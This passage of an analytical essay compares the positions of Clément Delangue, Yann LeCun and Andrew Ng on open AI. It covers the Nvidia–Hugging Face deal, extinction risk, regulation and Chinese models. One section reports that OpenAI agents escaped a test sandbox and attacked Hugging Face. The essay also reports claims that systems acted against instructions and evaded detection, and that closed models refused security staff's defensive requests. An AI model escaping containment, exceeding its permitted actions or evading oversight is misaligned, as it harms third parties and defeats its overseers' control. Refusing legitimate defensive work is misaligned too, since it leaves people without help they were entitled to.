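|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama statement, July 2023 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Published by Meta; Chaumond of Hugging Face signed |
| Mozilla's statement, October 2023 | Not among the 82 names displayed | Signed | Signed | Signatures are personal |
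| AI Alliance, December 2023 | No personal membership | No personal membership | No personal membership | Hugging Face and Meta joined |
| Public-goods letter, February 2025 | Signed | Not among the six named by Kahn | Not among the six named by Kahn | Signatures are personal |
| The ATOM Project, August 2025 | Signed | Not among the 15 notable names | Not among the 15 notable names | Signatures are personal |
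| Open-weights letter, July 2026 | No personal signatures | No personal signatures | No personal signatures | Hugging Face and Meta signed |

Mozilla's statement is the only one of these that two of the three men are known to have signed personally. The letters don't capture less formal support, such as Ng's public thanks to Delangue and LeCun after the veto of SB 1047, but they are much stronger evidence of a connection between Hugging Face and Meta than between Delangue and either LeCun or Ng.

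### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, put the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue. Investors had valued the company at $4.5 billion in 2023.

Delangue had approached Nvidia himself. In CNBC's interview *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue* (2026), he said open-source AI had reached a turning point over the summer and needed more resources and scale. The July attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that defenders needed open models. Huang said there were other bidders. The three founders and their staff are due to join Nvidia. Huang confirmed there would be a retention plan, which press reports had valued at up to $1 billion. Delangue declined to comment on it.

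Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models from every developer, and that users could choose their own software, cloud provider and chips. They would not need Nvidia hardware to build on the platform or run models through it. Delangue told CNBC that the platform would stay neutral and operate independently within Nvidia. Breaking these public assurances would damage Nvidia's reputation, but a competing chipmaker would have little to enforce, because they were made in a blog post and a television interview.

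The obvious objection to the sale is that it adds to the concentration of power Delangue has warned about since 2023. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) described the purchase as part of a push to dominate the wider industry. Nvidia will be the only owner of Hugging Face, which had refused its investment a year earlier.

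When a reporter asked about competition law, Delangue replied that Nvidia's deal to acquire Hugging Face would spread power. According to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*, he argued that companies that sell access to closed models currently hold the power in AI, and that an open platform backed by Nvidia would give them healthy competition. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models* (2026) quotes him calling a hub for open models "structurally, by definition, a de-concentration platform". He said that anyone unhappy with Nvidia's management could copy Hugging Face's open-source code and start again.

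The first part of this reply is somewhat persuasive. Nvidia doesn't need any particular model to win, and it earns more when many organisations train and run their own, so it has good reason to keep the platform open to all of them. But the reply is about competition between models, while the objection is also about chips and where developers find models. Nvidia could welcome every model and still gradually make the platform work best on its own hardware. SiliconANGLE suggested watching whether other chipmakers still get equal treatment in the documentation and whether Hugging Face's staff keep control of the platform's rules.

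SiliconANGLE considered the threat of a breakaway copy stronger than any promise. That seems too optimistic. Copying the code is easy, but a rival platform would also have to store millions of models, pay for the downloads and persuade developers to move. SiliconANGLE noted that Hugging Face found it hard to cover such costs from its revenue. The threat may deter Nvidia from openly excluding competitors, but it would do less to stop Nvidia from giving its own chips small advantages, because no single one would be worth the trouble of leaving.

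The deal doesn't show that Delangue and Huang hold the same beliefs. In the CNBC interview, Delangue described a choice between a future dominated by closed services and one in which everyone can own and build AI. Huang, whose company profits from both open and closed models, recommended that people use closed models as much as they can, and open ones where they need control over their own data or technology. The sale also doesn't prove that Delangue has stopped worrying about concentrated power. He may sincerely think that Nvidia is less dangerous than the companies selling closed models, though he also had a large financial reason to reach that conclusion.

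American competition authorities are now examining the same question. Reuters reported on 28 October that the Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The department has been investigating Nvidia's wider conduct for years, including its investments in other companies and whether it pressured its chip customers. At the time of the report, Nvidia expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

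## How they answered the same questions and events

Most of the letters leave out at least one of the three men, so the men's replies to the same questions are a better guide to how far they agree in detail. In the second half of 2026, reporters asked all three about human extinction, and Delangue and LeCun both responded publicly to an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

### Extinction risk

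All three dismiss the idea that AI will wipe out humanity. Delangue put the risk near zero at a WIRED event in Miami, and Ng still calls the warnings science fiction. LeCun isn't worried "at all", Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In the interview, the "zero concerns" quoted in the headline were about recent incidents in which AI agents had gone out of control.

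LeCun's reasons are mainly technical. In his June speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he said that language models are good at storing facts and repeating them at the right moment. He thought them inventive only in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. In Seoul on 12 October he added that AI improves gradually, in many separate fields, so an all-powerful system will not suddenly appear. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers.

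LeCun's exception for coding is large. Breaking into a computer system is mostly software work, and the attacker quickly learns whether an attempt has succeeded, so by his own account language models should do well at it. His point about fine-tuning also applies more to closed models than to open ones, because users of open models can undo the fine-tuning. A cyberattack is far less serious than extinction, and LeCun may be right that present systems are too narrow to take over the world, but his argument is much less reassuring about misuse.

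Ng relies more on his view that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, is far off. QOSHE's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026), a repost of a magazine article from March, reports his estimate that it is decades away. He expected the industry's next phase to come from agents that automate office work. Even if he is right about the timeline, such agents can do serious damage without general intelligence.

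According to Sina, Delangue thought secret development by a few large companies was the more realistic danger. He wanted many more developers to build, examine and improve models in public, so that they could keep one another in check. His reasons, as Sina reports them, don't include the limits of language models. The page for a July podcast, *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), similarly summarizes his view as being that the industry needs competition and not consolidation.

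This explains why Delangue worries about closed companies, but not why the risk of extinction should be near zero. Mutual checks can restrain a company that abuses its power, but they are less useful against accidents, which could happen in more places if more developers had very capable systems. Evidence that models had become much more capable would directly weaken LeCun's case. Delangue could accept the same evidence and worry more about concentrated power, because a more capable model gives its owner more power.

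### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Goodtech, a French site that campaigns for open-source software, counted about 17,600 malicious actions within a few hours. Hugging Face's security staff asked closed models for help, but these refused because their safety filters couldn't tell a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The staff then turned to an Nvidia-optimised version of GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

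Delangue described this experience to the UN Security Council by video link on 23 September. LeCun had argued for open-source AI before the same council about 21 months earlier, but without such an incident to cite. The other speakers were Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Amodei told the council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole".

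Delangue's main lesson from the incident was that defenders need models at least as good as the attackers' and must be able to use them without asking permission. The incident supports him, but publishing weights is not the only way to meet that need. A closed provider could verify security workers in advance and relax its filters for them. But approval takes time and leaves defenders dependent on the provider. In this case, one of the leading providers was also the company whose agents had caused the attack.

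Delangue also wanted companies to be required to disclose such incidents, including the logs that show what the agents did. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose an incident that preceded the attack, which strengthens the case for a legal duty. On disclosure, Delangue was close to people he usually opposes. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, while Altman wanted fast and accurate reporting systems. Delangue went further than Altman, at least in Goodtech's account, because he wanted the logs to be public.

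LeCun blamed the attack on poor engineering. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had also held OpenAI's management responsible.

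LeCun is probably right that a better sandbox would have stopped these agents, but his phrase "exactly what they've been asked to do" leaves out an important part of the problem. OpenAI had presumably not asked its agents to attack another company, and Stuart Russell and others have long warned about systems that pursue a task past the limits their developers had in mind. Bengio told the Security Council that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection. If so, developers can't rely on sandboxes alone, because they would have to improve them at least as fast as the systems inside them.

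Advocates of stricter oversight concluded from the attack that governments can't leave containment to the companies. US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. In a statement quoted in the newsletter thezvi (*AI #179 Part 2*), Lieu cited the incident as an example of a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bengio asked the Security Council for licensing of the most advanced AI.

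The timing of the attack gives their reading a considerable advantage. The agents did their damage during a test, before OpenAI had released anything, so a law covering only products and applications would have applied too late. Preventing a repeat requires rules, or at least reliable habits, for how companies develop and test models. This is a problem for Ng's distinction between technology and its uses, but less of one for open models, since the attack happened even though OpenAI kept its weights private throughout. A kill switch, like the shutdown duty in SB 1047, could cover only copies the developer controlled.

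### New law

Delangue's position on law is unclear. In mid-September, Bolt reported that Delangue thought existing cybercrime laws were likely to be sufficient for AI. Less than a week later, Delangue asked the Security Council for compulsory disclosure. These positions are compatible if he meant that hacking is already illegal and governments only need to learn about incidents sooner. Even so, a duty to publish an agent's logs would be a new rule for AI developers.

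Existing law may also be poorly suited to this kind of attack. Hacking laws usually require that someone meant to enter a system without permission, and here perhaps nobody did. Hugging Face could perhaps sue for negligence, but a court would have to decide how much care a company owes when it tests autonomous agents. Delangue has reportedly also favoured liability laws for such agents, which would help settle that question. Supporting them would take him further from the view that present law is enough.

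LeCun is more hostile to restrictions. In his June speech he compared limiting access to AI for security reasons with limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century, and called it "medieval obscurantism". He thought the danger from cyberattacks and biological weapons "very widely overstated", though he acknowledged that some of his friends disagreed. The printing press comparison works for a model that mainly helps people find and understand information, but less well for an agent that, unlike a book, can carry out an attack itself.

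LeCun's comparison in Seoul was more favourable to regulation. 박 reports that he thought AI development safer than building jet aircraft, if there were proper safety standards. Aviation is a strange model for someone who opposes regulating research and development, because authorities examine an aircraft's design and tests before it can carry passengers. He may have meant voluntary engineering standards, or rules for finished products only. In the same remarks he rejected calls to slow AI development.

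Ng has changed his position least. His newsletter in 2026 still described intense lobbying for laws that would capture regulators or suppress open source. He also objected when the American government and Anthropic each restricted what others could do with the most advanced models. According to The AI Wire's summary of an August 2026 interview, he blamed a "handful" of large laboratories for spreading fear to get rules that favour them. Of the three, only Delangue is known to have responded to the attack by asking for a new legal duty.

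People who worry about concentrated power don't always support open models or lighter rules. Abdul El-Sayed, then a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, feared that companies would build AI for "the interests of a few", according to CBS News' *Abdul El-Sayed says public oversight needed on AI* (2026). He wanted public oversight of those companies, whereas Delangue would give more people the technology.

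### Chinese open models

Delangue and LeCun disagreed about Chinese models more clearly in 2024 and 2025 than they do now. In late 2024 Delangue said on a French podcast that a Chinese chatbot would answer a question about Tiananmen differently from a French or American one. He worried that if China became by far the strongest country in AI, it could spread cultural values that Western countries might not want.

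Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at a much lower price. LeCun wrote on social media that people who saw China overtaking the United States were misreading the event, and that open models were overtaking closed ones. He pointed out that DeepSeek had built on open research, including work from Meta, and that others could now build on DeepSeek's. He was still at Meta, and his reply also defended the company's strategy. He was right that the knowledge spread in both directions, but that did not answer Delangue's worry about what the models would and wouldn't output.

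When Ng responded to DeepSeek in January 2025, he shared Delangue's concern about where models came from and LeCun's view that the answer was more openness. He welcomed cheap open models, but warned that if the United States obstructed open source, many businesses would end up using models that reflected Chinese values.

By August 2026 Delangue sounded more like LeCun. He told CNBC that Chinese developers were "clearly dominating on open models" and might lead at the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027, according to Quartz (2026). He attributed their progress to a culture of sharing knowledge, and said American laboratories were "building in silos". As of early December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are still American. Delangue also had a practical reason to value Chinese models, because his company had just used one to defend itself. His earlier concern about political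 censorship matters little when a model is analysing an attack, although a hidden security flaw would matter a great deal. Censorship matters much more in a chatbot that millions of people ask about history.

LeCun, meanwhile, had taken up a concern similar to Delangue's earlier one. In the June speech he said that no AI system is unbiased, and that dependence on a few American and Chinese companies would therefore endanger culture and democracy. He argued that people need a wide choice of AI assistants for the same reason they need a varied press.

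LeCun's proposed solution is Project Tapestry, which he started with colleagues at the AI Alliance after leaving Meta. Each country or institution trains a shared model on its own data and computers, and shares only the resulting parameters. The participants combine these, train again and repeat. Anyone can then fine-tune the finished model for a particular language or purpose. He said he had tried to persuade Meta's leaders to play an important part in such a project, but that it "didn't quite fly".

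The plan avoids sending private archives to a foreign company, but someone still has to decide how to combine the contributions, and that choice will affect the model's biases. Participants also need enough computing power. Hugging Face, Delangue's company, belongs to the AI Alliance, which connects it indirectly to LeCun. In the speech, LeCun named Nvidia, AMD and Intel among the participants, but not Hugging Face.

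### What Hugging Face restricts

Unlike LeCun and Ng, Delangue runs a company that has to decide every day what to publish. TIME reported in 2023 that he thought Hugging Face could stop harmful models from spreading by enforcing community standards. Its rules forbid some content, and users can report models that break them. Uploaders can require people to identify themselves or accept conditions before downloading a model. The company also scans files for malicious code and developed safetensors, a format that stores a model's numbers without any code that could run when someone opens the file.

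A 2022 case shows the use and limits of these rules. Yannic Kilcher, a researcher with a popular YouTube channel, trained a language model on posts from one of the most abusive boards on the forum 4chan and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Delangue joined the public discussion about it. The company first switched off the feature that let visitors try the model on its website, but still allowed downloads. It later disabled those too, but couldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

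BigScience, which Hugging Face helped run, also restricted the use of its own language model, BLOOM, which it released in 2022. The licence forbade certain uses, such as giving medical advice, so BLOOM isn't strictly open source, although the project published far more about its training than most companies do. Thomas Wolf, another co-founder of Hugging Face, likewise thought it best to be less dogmatic about the term, according to Fortune (2024), and called Meta's models "semi-open". He acknowledged that open models might be more vulnerable in the near term, until researchers learned to protect them better, but expected them to be safer in the long run.

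Hugging Face is therefore more moderate than a simple defender of openness. Delangue accepts that some models should not be available to everyone, and his company has acted on that view. LeCun's comparison with the printing press makes such restrictions harder to justify, although he too had told the Senate in 2023 that not every model should be open.

But these are the company's own rules, and it can change them. Hugging Face has also hosted many models that users deliberately trained to stop refusing requests, so its rules are not a general ban on removing safeguards. The company has so far focused mainly on illegal or abusive content and malicious files. It doesn't test whether each uploaded model could help someone make biological weapons, which would be very expensive with millions of models. The platform's rules are therefore a weak substitute for testing a powerful model before its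 release, at least for the dangers that Bengio and Amodei emphasise.

### How they talk about opponents

LeCun criticizes his opponents far more personally than Delangue or Ng does. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to automate espionage, he told Senator Chris Murphy that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him. He accused them of using dubious studies to regulate open models out of existence. In the October 2026 interview with Forlini, he called Amodei "deluded" and "crazy". He also called effective altruism "super toxic". The movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much effort into AI risk. Amodei has denied being an adherent.

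It is hard to accuse someone both of exaggerating a danger to win favourable rules and of being deluded about it, because a deluded person believes what he says. LeCun might reply that Anthropic's leaders are sincere and also benefit from the rules they want. He and Ng now disagree about whether the warnings help the companies. Ng thinks they do, but LeCun told Forlini they were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

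Ng is blunt too, but he usually criticizes groups rather than individuals. In his newsletter, he has written of an "anti-AI coalition" that looks for arguments to slow progress. That phrase covers people with very different motives and makes it easy to overlook someone like Bengio, who has no AI company to protect and wants to slow some work because he thinks it is dangerous.

Delangue mostly criticises how companies work. He objects to "building in silos" and developing models behind closed doors, which a laboratory could address by publishing more. His focus on practices may be partly temperament and partly business, since Hugging Face hosts open models from companies, including OpenAI, that keep their best ones closed. It also leaves him freer to agree with his opponents on particular measures, as he did with Altman and Bengio on reporting incidents.
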